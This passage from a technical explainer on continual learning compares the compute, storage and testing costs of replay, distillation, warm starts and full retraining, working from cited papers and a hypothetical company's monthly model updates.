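Lost training time explains much of this result. On landmarks, the final gap between the baseline and distillation was 11.4 percentage points with 40 iterations per step and 3.9 points with 400. The comparison was also slightly unfair to distillation, which got two thirds of the baseline's iterations. If, as the researchers assume, a forward pass takes half as much compute as a backward pass, it should have got three quarters, or 300 iterations instead of 267. The missing iterations might matter for the one-point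 gaps on ImageNet, but they probably don't account for the nine-point gap on landmarks.

Access to all past data also removed the problem that distillation was designed to solve. The experiment shows that distillation is a poor use of compute when the old data are available. An owner who has had to delete the old data cannot use the simple baseline.

Training only the last layer also saved compute, allowing three times as many iterations within the same compute budget. On landmarks, this ended 23.7 points behind training the whole network, but the gap shrank to 9.5 points when the network was first pretrained on a much broader set of a billion Instagram images.

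In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) found further support for simple replay in systems with plenty of storage but limited processor time. With enough stored examples, simple replay outperformed leading methods while using a fraction of their processor time. They tested both image classifiers and language models that learn to follow new kinds of instruction. Their own improved method uses about as much processor time as replay.

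Some newer benchmarks also set equal budgets. *CLIMB* (2026), which covers learning image features without labels, gives its main methods the same number of backward passes. This is stricter than comparing accuracy alone, but it doesn't count extra forward passes, such as those through the old model in distillation.

When old examples are unavailable, combining several methods of preventing forgetting can be worth the extra compute. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, trained a four-billion-parameter language model on a hundred sets of questions and answers, one after another, without keeping any earlier examples. With plain fine-tuning, the final model answered 1.2% of the questions correctly. Their best method reached 34.9%. It merged each task's LoRA adapter into the model before starting the next, and combined Synaptic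 Intelligence, distillation and replay of examples that the previous model had generated.

That method pairs each new example with a generated one and runs the old model on both. By the count for LoRA training, this takes as much compute as six forward passes instead of two, about three times the compute of plain fine-tuning if the generated examples are of similar length. Generating up to 300 examples before each task adds more. The total still grows linearly with the number of tasks, because neither amount depends on how many came before. But the model forgot most of what it had learned and lost much of its general ability in mathematics and other subjects.

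### When data arrive faster than the model can train

Some models receive a continuous stream, such as posts on a social network, and must make predictions on each batch as it arrives. If an update takes longer than the gap between batches, the model has to skip some of the data. *DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a ratio ρ, the compute a method needs per batch divided by the compute available for each batch. If batches of b examples arrive at r examples per second and the processor performs P operations per second, the available compute is P × b/r. If ρ is above 1, the model skips ρ − 1 batches for every one it trains on.

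The company's monthly updates are far from this limit. A plain update takes 4.6 days, so ρ is about 0.15, and the company could replay up to five times as much old data as new without falling behind.

The tightest setting that Arockiaraj and colleagues tested allowed compute equal to one forward pass per batch. Simple replay needed six times that much, so it trained on one batch in six. Their LwF baseline needed eight times as much, and MIR, which searches for the stored examples most at risk of being forgotten, needed 15 times as much. GSS, which compares gradients to decide what to store, needed 36 times as much, so it trained on one batch in 36.

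On a stream of photographs in a hundred categories whose appearance changes over the years, simple replay classified 73.1% of images correctly with three forward passes' worth of compute per batch and 52.2% with one. The same cut in compute reduced GSS's accuracy from 30.6% to 4.8%. Accuracy also depended on the method, even at equal compute. ACE, a variant of replay that needs the same compute as simple replay, scored 62.7% with the smallest budget.

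*Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) tested whether methods that need more computation do badly only because they train on fewer examples. The researchers slowed simple replay with extra training steps until it skipped as much data as each of these methods. The methods still trailed replay by up to 3.5%, so in this test their extra computation helped less than the same amount used for ordinary training steps.

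DuoCL avoids skipping by splitting the work. Prediction already requires a forward pass through the network, and DuoCL uses the features this produces for every batch to update a running summary. It calculates the final layer directly from this summary, without a backward pass. A slower process retrains the rest of the network on a sample of recent data, as the budget allows. On the same hundred-category stream, DuoCL scored 84.0% with the largest budget and 83.9% with the smallest.

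Such a small difference suggests that the pretrained features and the direct calculation account for most of the performance. The slower process contributes more when the data move away from what the network first learned, adding between 3.6 and 4 points after a switch from clean to distorted images.

### Tuning and testing

Published training costs usually cover one run with settings already chosen. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) notes that researchers often choose these settings by rerunning the whole task sequence for each candidate, using data from every task.

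Zhang and colleagues reported the cost of their search. They had 90 combinations of methods and settings, so training each on all hundred tasks would have taken 9,000 task-trainings. Instead, they trained all 90 on ten tasks, kept the best 45 up to task 20, the best 23 up to task 50 and the best ten to the end:

90 × 10 + 45 × 10 + 23 × 30 + 10 × 50 = 2,540

The search took 25 times as many task-trainings as the final run, and half as many as full retraining would need over a hundred tasks. It was also repeated with three random seeds on each of three datasets. A developer could search less thoroughly, because the ranking after ten tasks closely matched the final one, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.95. Stopping there would have taken 900 task-trainings.

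*Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) uses a more realistic procedure, tuning on one part of the stream and then making a single pass over the rest. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) goes further and tunes each method on one set of tasks before testing it on another. Even the methods that did relatively well in this test often needed too much training time or too many parameters.

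Trying k settings at every update multiplies the training cost of both approaches by k, so the ratio between them stays the same. But a poor choice does longer-lasting damage in continual training, because the next update starts from the resulting model.

The standard measures that Wang and colleagues describe require testing the model on every task so far after each update. For T tasks, this takes T(T + 1)/2 tests with either approach.

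Testing on every task so far after each update adds proportionally much more compute to continual training than to full retraining. Suppose each task's test set is a tenth the size of its training set and every run makes one pass. Testing then adds about 3% to the compute of full retraining, however many tasks there are. With plain continual training, the total compute used for testing equals the total used for training by task 59 and exceeds it after that.

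In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, testing probably took more compute overall than plain fine-tuning. They tested the model on the same questions it had trained on. For a dataset with 100 questions per task, 5,050 tests required 505,000 answers. Training made ten passes over 10,000 questions, which with LoRA takes about as much compute as 200,000 forward passes.

An owner can keep the amount of testing constant by dividing a fixed number of test questions among all the tasks so far. With 10,000 questions and a hundred tasks, each task gets 100. An accuracy near 50% then has a standard error of five percentage points, so the owner could easily miss a small loss on one old task.

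## How much past data must be kept, and what keeping it costs

Full retraining and warm starts both need an archive of past data that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Most other methods replace some or all of this archive with other information, such as statistics about the model's weights.

Suppose the language-model company stores each token and each weight in four bytes. A month's text then takes 40 GB and a copy of the model takes 4 GB. The table shows what the company would store after twelve monthly subjects, excluding the current model, which every method needs.

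| What the company keeps | Growth with the number of tasks | Storage in December |
|---|---|---|
| All text, for full retraining or a warm start | Linear | 480 GB |
| A tenth of each subject's text, for replay | Linear | 48 GB |
| A fixed store of 2 billion tokens, for replay | None | 8 GB |
| A copy of the previous model, for distillation | None | 4 GB |
| Old weights and importance values, for EWC with one running penalty | None | 8 GB |
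| Old weights and importance values for every task, for the original EWC | Linear | 96 GB |
| A separate model for each subject | Linear | 48 GB |
| An adapter with ten million weights for each subject | Linear | 0.5 GB |

Once a fixed-size store is full, each new example replaces an old one, and the rule for discarding examples determines how long those from early tasks remain. *The Recycler* (2026) describes a system that trains models on the output of running simulations and stores samples in two buffers. New samples enter the first buffer, and those used most often in training move to the second, which drops samples at random when full.

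This rule favours recent data. If the second buffer holds K samples, each arrival removes any given sample with probability 1/K, so a sample's chance of surviving m arrivals is about e^(−m/K). A buffer with room for one task's examples would retain about 0.005% of the first task after ten more tasks. Reservoir sampling, a common alternative, would retain about 9% under the same conditions, because it admits the i-th example with probability K/i, which gives all examples so far an equal chance of being in the store. The Recycler can also recover data that the buffers have lost by drawing random samples from disk.

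In robot learning, replay sometimes needs little stored data. *Beyond Expert Replay* (2026) keeps 100 frames from each old task, or 900 by the tenth task. Each frame includes two 224-pixel camera views, so the images take about 270 MB without compression. In *RIFAR* (2026), replay scored 90.7 with ten stored demonstrations per task and 91.8 with 50, on a measure of success over the whole stream. The paper's own method scored 91.0 and used about a quarter of the storage needed for ten demonstrations per task, because it keeps compact records of starting states instead of complete demonstrations.

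### Images, weights and statistics in megabytes

Counting examples doesn't help compare a method that stores images with one that stores weights. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) implements 19 methods in one library and converts everything they store into megabytes. It distinguishes five kinds of storage: images, features (a network's intermediate outputs), copies of models, added parameters, and prompts (small learned inputs that steer a frozen pretrained network).

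The conversion multiplies the number of stored values by the bytes each one takes, which is one for a colour value in an image and four for a weight. iCaRL, the method that combines replay with distillation, stores 2,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 6.14 MB. The old model that it uses for distillation has 472,756 weights, or 1.89 MB, and the current model takes the same again:

6.14 + 1.89 + 1.89 ≈ 9.93 MB

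GPM blocks weight changes in directions that mattered for earlier tasks. It stores these directions in five square matrices and keeps no images, but the matrices take 23.4 MB, more than twice iCaRL's total.

Li and colleagues compared methods at equal budgets, counting only the storage beyond the current model, which would put iCaRL at about 8 MB. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, iCaRL's final accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91.4% with 100 MB. WA reached 82.3% with nearly 100 MB. EWC and LwF used little storage but did poorly, especially on the harder datasets.

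The largest budget, 100 MB, has room for up to 65% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which take 154 MB uncompressed. The steep rise in accuracy therefore mainly shows that replay gets closer to joint training as it stores more of the dataset.

Methods built on large pretrained networks needed much less additional storage. RanPAC, which passes the frozen network's features through a fixed random layer before classifying them, reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 16 MB. On another dataset, raising its storage from 16 to 439 MB improved accuracy only from 88.3% to 89.6%.

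However, these budgets leave out the pretrained network. A vision transformer of the size used here has about 86 million weights and takes up about 344 MB, more than twice as much as the whole CIFAR-100 training set. Leaving it out is reasonable only if the device already runs such a network.

The figures for L2P, a prompt method, also conflict. They are 0.49 MB in the worked example and over 440 MB in the discussion of results, which describes L2P as far less efficient than a rival that uses about 16 MB. The larger figure may include the frozen network. L2P would be one of the most compact methods in the comparison by the smaller figure.

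For small language models, *MIITA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a single storage limit for replay examples, summaries, adapters and statistics together. The method stores the direction in which each training example would push the model's final internal state, and merges examples that push in nearly the same direction. If the model's internal width is 2,048, each direction takes 8 KB, as much as a text of 2,048 tokens, so the method saves space on short examples only if it can merge many of them.

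### Disks and processors

*Same accuracy, twice as fast* compares the costs of storage and training for ImageNet-21k, a 1.13 TB collection of images. Storing it on hard disks costs about $12, at $11 per terabyte. The paper puts one training run of a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of small patches, at $981 on older processors and $778 on newer ones.

Two parts of this estimate need correcting. At $0.023 per gigabyte, storing 1.13 TB in the cloud would cost $26 a month, not the $30.13 given in the paper. The paper's figure matches 1.31 TB, so two digits may have been swapped. The training time of 3.5 days on eight processors is for the translation model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

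The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D allows an estimate for an actual vision model. The 86-million-weight version cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches, each of which counts as a token. For about 14 million images, one pass takes

6 × (86 × 10⁶) × 196 × (14 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The processor in the company example would need about 2.6 hours for one pass, which costs about $11 at the paper's rate of $4.05 an hour. Training for ninety passes, as in the joint ImageNet run in Harun and colleagues' comparison, would cost about $960. The original estimate is therefore about right for this model, though by coincidence. Training a model with 300 million weights for the same number of passes would cost about $3,300.

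A single pass with the smaller model costs about as much as the disk, so the large gap between training and storage costs comes from making many passes. With text, one pass is enough to create a large gap. Training the company's model on one month's text costs about $450, while 40 GB of disk costs 44 cents. The language model performs about 1.5 billion operations per stored byte, compared with about 1.3 million for the vision model.

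These prices date from 2023 and 2024, and a shortage could raise storage prices. But for the 90-pass run, storage would cost as much as training only if disk prices reached about $850 per terabyte. Even if disk prices tripled and processor rents halved, training would cost about 13 times as much as storage.

Renting storage narrows the gap between storage and training costs, because the owner pays every month. After about three years, the rent for ImageNet-21k would match the cost of the 90-pass run. If the archive also grows every month, the total rent grows quadratically, like the compute for full retraining.

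The company would still pay only about $72 in rent over its first year. Full retraining every month would cost about $35,000 in processor time, compared with about $5,400 for training on each month's text once. The company could therefore keep the whole archive even if it seldom trained on it.

Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, reached a similar conclusion for a stream of 39 million photographs. They estimate that buying disks to store it would have cost $350 million in 1987 and $83 in 2017, while training on it with replay costs over $2,000. The disk price implies about 4.2 TB of data, so renting cloud storage at the rate above would cost more than $2,000 in less than two years.

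The method takes advantage of cheap storage. A frozen network turns each photograph into 256 numbers, and the program saves these with the correct label. To classify a new photograph, it finds the most similar saved entries and takes a majority vote of their labels. An approximate search index cuts the comparisons for each prediction from about 30 million to a few hundred. At four bytes each, the saved numbers take up about 40 GB plus the index, roughly a hundredth of the space the photographs take up.

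With this method, Prabhu, Cai and colleagues beat earlier methods by more than 20% in accuracy on two large streams, even though they let those methods keep all past images. The saved entries don't change when new data arrive, so training cannot overwrite them. But the network that produces the features stays fixed, so the method depends on how well those features suit later tasks.

Benchmarks often allow far less storage than a model's owner could afford. Cho and colleagues note that many image benchmarks allow 20 stored examples per class, about 4% of the training data. At the 2024 prices they give, an hour on a cloud machine with eight processors costs more than storing a terabyte for a month.

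They also found that larger stores reduced forgetting but made new tasks harder to learn. One reason is that replaying a larger store leaves a smaller share of training for the new task. Suppose ten tasks of equal size arrive, and each update trains once on the new data and once on the whole store. The tenth task makes up about 74% of its update if the store holds 4% of the old data, but only 10% if the store holds all of it.

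### Limits other than price

Factory data can be cheap to keep. *Application of Data Stream Processing Technologies in Industry 4.0* (2019) describes a manufacturer that collected about 800 GB a month, mostly from some 250 machines it had sold, and had deleted none of it by late 2015. At that rate, five years of data would fit on about $530 worth of disks. The data was difficult to use because its format changed with new software releases, and no application yet used the stored sensor data.

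In arc welding too, past data usually remain accessible. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) therefore uses replay to update a model that predicts weld quality, but only when incoming data appear to differ from the data it was trained on. By the later stages of the stream, this worked about as well as updating continuously.

Cameras produce far more data. The robot in *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) records seven image and depth streams, along with touch, motion and laser-scanner data. If each of the seven streams had 640 × 480 pixels, three bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second, they would fill about 17 TB a day before compression. Disks to hold one robot's data would cost over $180 a day, so a fleet's operator would have to compress the recordings heavily or discard some of them.

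Very small devices can store much less past data. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on such devices, finds that the replay store usually takes up so much memory that the memory needed for the backward pass is unlikely to be the bottleneck. Some systems therefore store heavily compressed features, in one case with a single bit per value, and another stores a few synthetic examples in place of many real ones.

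Legal duties can force an owner to delete data that would cost almost nothing to keep. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) cites the "right to be forgotten" in EU data protection law as one reason old data may disappear, and gives medical records as another case. A licence to use text or images may also expire.

When a record must be deleted, full retraining leaves it out of the next model's training data. Continual training starts from weights that the record helped to shape, so deleting the file doesn't remove the record's influence. Stored features, old model copies and generated examples may also preserve some of the deleted information. An owner who expects many deletion requests therefore has a reason to prefer full retraining, even when it takes more compute.

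Developers who build on someone else's model may never have had the old data, because many organisations release a model's weights without its training data. In that case, they cannot retrain the model from scratch on the original mixture. They can replay only their own data, public data that resemble the original, or text that the model generates.

### How much a learner has to remember

*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) proved a worst-case lower bound on how much information a learner must keep to do well on every task. The learner visits the tasks once, in order, and can draw unlimited examples from the current task. The bound covers only the memory it carries from one task to the next. There is a single classifier that makes no errors on any task, and the learner must end with an error of at most ε on each one, with a probability of at least 99%.

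The result also depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. For any ε up to 1%, Chen and colleagues constructed a family with a VC dimension of 2d for which any such learner needs memory on the order of

k × d × b/ε bits

for k + 1 tasks, where b is the number of bits per example and must be large enough relative to the logarithm of kd/ε. The memory therefore grows linearly with the number of tasks, as it would with a separate learner for each one. A classifier that fits all the tasks takes only about d × b bits to write down, so the difficulty is finding it without going back to earlier tasks.

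A simplified version of the proof treats the learner's memory as a message. Alice trains the learner on k groups of d points each, all labeled 1, and passes its memory to Bob. Bob trains it on a long list of points labeled 0, all from one randomly chosen group, and passes the memory to Charlie. Charlie must give the label of a single point from that group. Alice doesn't know which group will be chosen, so if she sends much less than k × d bits, her message contains almost nothing about Charlie's point. Bob would then have to describe his own list, which also takes on the order of k × d bits.

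Repeated passes over the tasks sharply reduce the memory needed. With c passes, the learner needs about d × b × (k/ε)^(2/c), ignoring factors that grow more slowly. For a hundred tasks and an error of 1%, k/ε is 10,000, so the learner needs about 100 times d × b with four passes and about 10 times with eight. But it can make more passes only if the old tasks are still available, so the owner saves working memory but still has to keep the archive.

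In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) asked what a learner must remember so that it never fails an earlier task. A setting of the weights is acceptable for a task if, for example, its error on that task is below a limit. After every update, the learner's weights must be acceptable for all tasks so far.

The two-weight model from the first section illustrates their result. Every pair of weights on the line a + b = 2 solves the model's first task, the input (1, 1) with answer 2. Training stops at one of these pairs, but a later task might require any other pair on the line. A learner that stores only its current weights cannot determine which other pairs would still solve the first task.

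Knoblauch and colleagues say a learner has "perfect memory" if it can reconstruct at least one setting from every group of equivalent settings that remain acceptable. Their proof assumes that the learner's record contains only acceptable settings and that a setting never returns to the record once ruled out. It also assumes that, for any setting, some possible sequence of tasks would leave only that setting and its equivalents acceptable.

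A learner can have perfect memory without keeping all the raw data. In the two-weight model, the single example from the first task determines the whole line of weights that solve that task, so a second example such as (2, 2) with answer 4 would add nothing. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the need to preserve the solutions that remain after each task explains why replay tends to work better than penalties on weight changes.

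Their other theorem is that such learning is NP-hard if the possible sets of acceptable settings include all polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Their example is a linear model with a limit on its errors. But if that learner keeps its data, each data point gives two linear inequalities, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy them all in polynomial time. The theorem also doesn't show that joint training is easier, since joint training must also find a setting that is acceptable for every task.

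In linear regression, the learner can replace all its past data with two running totals, one of the products of every pair of input features and one of the products of each feature with the correct answer. With N features, these totals contain N² + N numbers, which take about 17 MB for 2,048 features. They give exactly the same solution as joint training, however many tasks have arrived.

The same kind of table for a billion weights would need about 10¹⁸ numbers, and it would only approximate the behaviour of a neural network. EWC avoids such a table by storing one importance value per weight, but these values don't capture how weights interact. In the two-weight model, they could show that both weights matter, but not that raising one can make up for lowering the other.

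## Starting from the old model while keeping all the data

A warm start continues training the old model on data from every subject so far, so the company's model should not forget the contracts. But it saves compute only if training can stop sooner than it would from random weights.

In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) measured a case where training from the old model doesn't stop sooner. Shepard trained a compact memory that a language model reads in place of patient records, and continued training from the previous version whenever a new record arrived. By the thirteenth update, continuing on the data from all 14 records cost about 6% more than training a new memory from scratch.

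With only half of the earlier data, that update took about half as much training as a fresh run. The memory then answered 51.8% of questions correctly, compared with 52.5% with all the data, a difference too small for the test to detect. With none of the earlier data, the update took about one-fifteenth as much training as a fresh run, but the memory scored 37.5%, little better than the 35.0% of a memory that was never updated.

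### Why the old weights can reduce accuracy

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on a random half of CIFAR-10 and then on the whole dataset. They trained a second network on the whole dataset from random weights. Both fit the training images equally well, but the warm-started network classified 74.4% of unseen images correctly and the fresh one 78.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%.

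The warm-started network kept training on the first half of the images, and both halves were random samples of the same dataset, so neither forgetting nor a change in the data can explain the gap. Logistic regression, a simpler model that cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, lost less than one percentage point from warm starting in every test. A neural network can fit the same training images with many different sets of weights, and some of these work worse on new images.

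Even a few passes over the first half of the data hurt the network's later performance. Ash and Adams then tried different learning rates and batch sizes. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights were so different from their starting weights that training had in effect discarded the old model.

One possible cause is an imbalance between old and new examples. The old network already classifies its old images with near certainty, so they produce small gradients, while new images produce large ones. Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called shrink-and-perturb, which changes the weights once before each new run:

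θ_start = α × θ_old + β × θ_random

Here θ_old is the old weights, θ_random is random weights, α is a number between 0 and 1, and β is small. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives an ordinary warm start, while setting α to 0 leaves only random weights.

In a simplified network with L layers, multiplying every weight by α < 1 multiplies the output scores by α^L. The highest-scoring class stays the same, but its probability falls. Suppose that, on an old example, a three-layer network scores the correct one of two classes 5 points higher than the other, giving it a probability of 99.3%. With α = 0.6, the lead shrinks to 0.6³ × 5 = 1.08 points and the probability to about 75%. The gradient at the output is proportional to the gap between this probability and 100%, which grows from 0.7% to 25%. The old example therefore affects training again, although the network still classifies it correctly.

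Ash and Adams also added CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time, training on all the images so far after each addition. Ordinary warm starts were much faster than fresh runs, but their accuracy fell further behind as data accumulated. Shrink-and-perturb with α = 0.6 matched the accuracy of fresh runs and still trained much faster. Smaller values of α made training slower.

The imbalance in gradients may not be the whole explanation. In the *Same accuracy, twice as fast* experiments, it disappeared after about 100 of nearly 40,000 iterations.

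### Many updates in a row

An owner who uses warm starts for years keeps training the same weights. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects a network's ability to learn. They trained image networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, without returning to old ones. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet picture. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

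Warm starting can reduce accuracy even when training includes all the old data. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues added the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time, each time training an 18-layer network on all the classes so far. The warm-started network was at first more accurate than one retrained from scratch, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Many of its internal units had become almost inactive. Shrink-and-perturb reduced the loss of accuracy, and continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values, eliminated it.

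On a larger dataset, warm starts did better over time. In *Step Out and Seek Around*, Shen, Yin and colleagues (2024) split ImageNet into ten random parts and, at each stage, trained a ResNet-50 on all the parts so far.

| Stage | Trained from scratch | Ordinary warm start | Shrink-and-perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.11% | 59.96% | 61.64% |
| 5 | 71.94% | 71.49% | 72.66% |
| 8 | 75.97% | 76.20% | 76.42% |
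| 10 | 77.30% | 77.61% | 77.83% |

The ordinary warm start overtook fresh training at stage 8. Shen and colleagues used the same training recipe for every method, so the table shows differences in accuracy but no saving in compute.

The three sequences gave different results, perhaps because they differed in several ways. Ash and Adams used small batches of data and a constant learning rate. Dohare and colleagues added new classes. Shen and colleagues added more images of the same classes, about 128,000 at a time, and restarted the learning-rate schedule at each stage. A developer therefore cannot assume that an early advantage or deficit from a warm start will last.

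Language models can lose plasticity too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Training cycled through eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After each cycle, they tested how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The two smallest models got worse at this from the start, while the 83-million-parameter model got worse only after the seventh cycle. Models trained on a constant mixture of languages also lost plasticity, so mixing old and new data doesn't necessarily prevent it.

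The 83-million-parameter model had by then processed 280 billion tokens, about 3,400 per parameter. With full-length warm starts, the company's model would have processed only 780 tokens per parameter by December. But the number of tokens at onset grows more slowly than model size, so a larger model would reach onset with fewer tokens per parameter.

### Four ways to shorten the run

*Same accuracy, twice as fast* (Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars) tested whether a warm start can match full retraining with less compute. In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 already trained on 70 classes of CIFAR-100 had to learn the other 30 while training on the images of all 100. Each result is an average over five repetitions.

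They measured the speed-up as

L100 = iterations for the fresh run to reach its final accuracy / iterations for the other run to reach the same accuracy

An L100 of 2 means a run matches the fresh network's final accuracy in half as many iterations. All iterations process 128 images through the same network, so they take about the same compute.

With no changes to its training, the warm-started network reached 65.26% accuracy, compared with 65.92% for the fresh one. It never caught up, so it has no L100. The researchers then made four changes.

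They applied shrink-and-perturb with α = 0.4 and β = 0.001. Other values of β made no visible difference.

They also added a penalty for moving away from the initial weights:

λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the network's random initial weights, and λ is 0.01. This penalty pulls the weights back towards their initial values to preserve the ability to learn, whereas EWC's penalty pulls them towards those of the trained old model to prevent forgetting.

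The third change was to sample very easy and very hard old images less often. While training the old model, the researchers recorded the share of passes in which it classified each image correctly. They made the easiest 10% and the hardest 10% only a tenth as likely to appear in a batch. The network had little left to learn from the easy images, and it never learned the hardest ones, some of which may have had wrong labels. Removing both groups entirely slowed learning only a little, so an owner could also delete a fifth of the old images. Balancing old and new images in each batch, a common practice in replay, made no difference.

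Finally, they shortened the learning-rate schedule. Training normally starts with large weight changes and ends with small ones. Here, the full schedule lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve over 39,100 iterations. The paper describes this as 50 passes over CIFAR-100, but at 128 images per iteration it is 100. The shortest schedule lowered the learning rate by the same amount in a quarter of the iterations.

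The table shows the effect of these changes on warm-started and fresh networks. Every L100 is relative to the fresh network without changes.

| Changes | Warm start: accuracy | Warm start: L100 | Fresh: accuracy | Fresh: L100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.26% | Not reached | 65.92% | 1.00 |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 66.43% | 1.20 | 65.06% | Not reached |
| Penalty towards initial weights | 68.60% | 1.66 | 67.90% | 1.51 |
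| Fewer very easy and hard images | 66.65% | 1.31 | 66.61% | 1.31 |
| Quarter-length schedule | 64.15% | Not reached | 63.72% | Not reached |
| The first three changes | 69.47% | 1.84 | 68.31% | 1.52 |
| All four changes | 68.26% | 5.32 | 63.74% | Not reached |

Some of the improvement has little to do with the old model's weights, because two of the changes also helped the fresh network. The penalty raised accuracy by 2.0 points for the fresh network and 3.3 for the warm-started one, and choosing images by difficulty raised it by 0.7 and 1.4 points. The old weights mattered most with the short schedule. With all four changes and a quarter of the usual training time, the warm-started network beat the full-length fresh run without changes by 2.3 points. The fresh network with the same changes fell 2.2 points short of it.

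A higher L100 doesn't always mean a better final model. Combining shrink-and-perturb with the choice of images gave an L100 of 2.53 at full length, with a best accuracy of 66.76%. Adding the penalty raised the best accuracy to 69.47% but lowered L100 to 1.84, because the network took longer to pass 65.92%.

### Where the factor of 2.7 comes from

The paper's headline saving is "up to 2.7x", much less than the 5.32 in the table, because the baseline and schedule differ. The 5.32 compares a quarter-length schedule with a fresh network that lacks the penalty. Adding the penalty to the fresh network raises the target from 65.92% to 67.90% and lowers L100 to 4.34. Against this stronger baseline, L100 is 2.56 with a half-length schedule and 1.45 with the full schedule.

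A chart for the split into 70 old and 30 new classes shows the 2.7 but doesn't give the schedule. The closest result to it for that split is 2.56, from the half-length schedule, so the chart probably shows a similar run.

The researchers also varied the number of old and new classes. All the speed-ups below use the stronger baseline.

| Old + new classes | Full schedule | Half schedule | Quarter schedule |
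|---|---|---|---|
| 90 + 10 | 1.41 | 2.65 | 4.47 |
| 70 + 30 | 1.45 | 2.56 | 4.34 |
| 50 + 50 | 1.35 | 2.37 | Not reached |
| 30 + 70 | 1.31 | 2.30 | Not reached |

The speed-up depends little on how much the old model has already learned. Training on the new classes alone would process 10% of the data in the 90 + 10 split and 70% in the 30 + 70 split, a sevenfold difference. Yet with the half-length schedule, L100 falls only from 2.65 to 2.30.

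These figures assume that training stops as soon as the network reaches the fresh run's accuracy, which an owner who hasn't done the fresh run doesn't know. If the owner completes the shorter schedule instead, the saving is a factor of 2 or 4. An owner can also halve the compute without using the old model, at a small loss of accuracy. A half-length fresh run with the penalty reached 67.14%, 0.8 points below the full-length run.

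Half-length warm starts were also faster on four other image collections. L100 was 2.92 on CIFAR-10, 2.24 on product photographs from a shopping website, 3.09 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and 2.75 on a 200-class subset. The fresh networks in these tests had no penalty, so the speed-ups would probably be smaller against the stronger baseline. An ordinary warm start reached the fresh network's accuracy only on the product photographs.

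In another test, the old data were product photographs and the new data were customers' pictures of the same products. An ordinary warm start was nearly as fast as the improved one, but its final accuracy was considerably lower. The old weights seem easier to reuse when the classes stay the same.

### What a speed-up does to the cumulative cost

If every run after the first is s times faster than full retraining, the total for T equal tasks is

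1 + (T(T + 1)/2 − 1)/s

in units of one task's training. A constant speed-up therefore divides almost the whole total by s but leaves its growth quadratic. With s = 2.56, the company would need about 31 units by December instead of 78, or 144 days on its processor instead of 361. Training on each month's text once would still take only 12 units.

The growth rate changes only if the speed-up increases with the number of tasks. The table compares several possibilities, where t is the number of the current run.

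| Speed-up in run t | Units for 10 tasks | Units for 100 tasks | Units for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 5,050 | 500,500 |
| Always 2.56 after the first run | 22 | 1,973 | 195,508 |
| Square root of t | 22 | 671 | 21,097 |
| t | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Some evidence suggests that the speed-up grows with repeated updates. In a longer experiment, *Same accuracy, twice as fast* started with 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and added five at a time, up to all 100. At each of the ten additions, the improved warm start reached the fresh network's accuracy sooner than the fresh network did, and its L100 kept rising. The continual model needed much less training in total than the fresh models did combined. Dohare and colleagues had also added five classes at a time, but their ordinary warm start ended up behind a fresh network. The paper charts the rise in L100 but doesn't list the speed-ups,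 and ten updates are too few to establish a long-term growth rate.

Garg and colleagues included a method that starts from the old model and trains on all the image and caption data so far, but uses the same compute budget every year. Its total compute therefore grows linearly with the number of years, and its run in year t uses 1/t as much compute as full retraining. This t-fold speed-up follows from the budget the researchers set, and the method achieves it only if the resulting model is good enough.

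With a fixed budget, the network also trains less on each example as data accumulate. If the budget for each new task were ten passes over one task's data, with examples drawn evenly from all the data so far, the network would see each example of the hundredth task 0.1 times on average. Giving new data a larger share avoids this, but the network then trains less on the old data.

In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer tested whether old tasks need less practice over time. Their small network answered yes-or-no questions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as whether a picture contained a red object. They added one question at a time, up to ten. In each run, half the examples were about the newest question, and the other half were split equally among the old ones. Training continued until the network reached 95% accuracy on every question.

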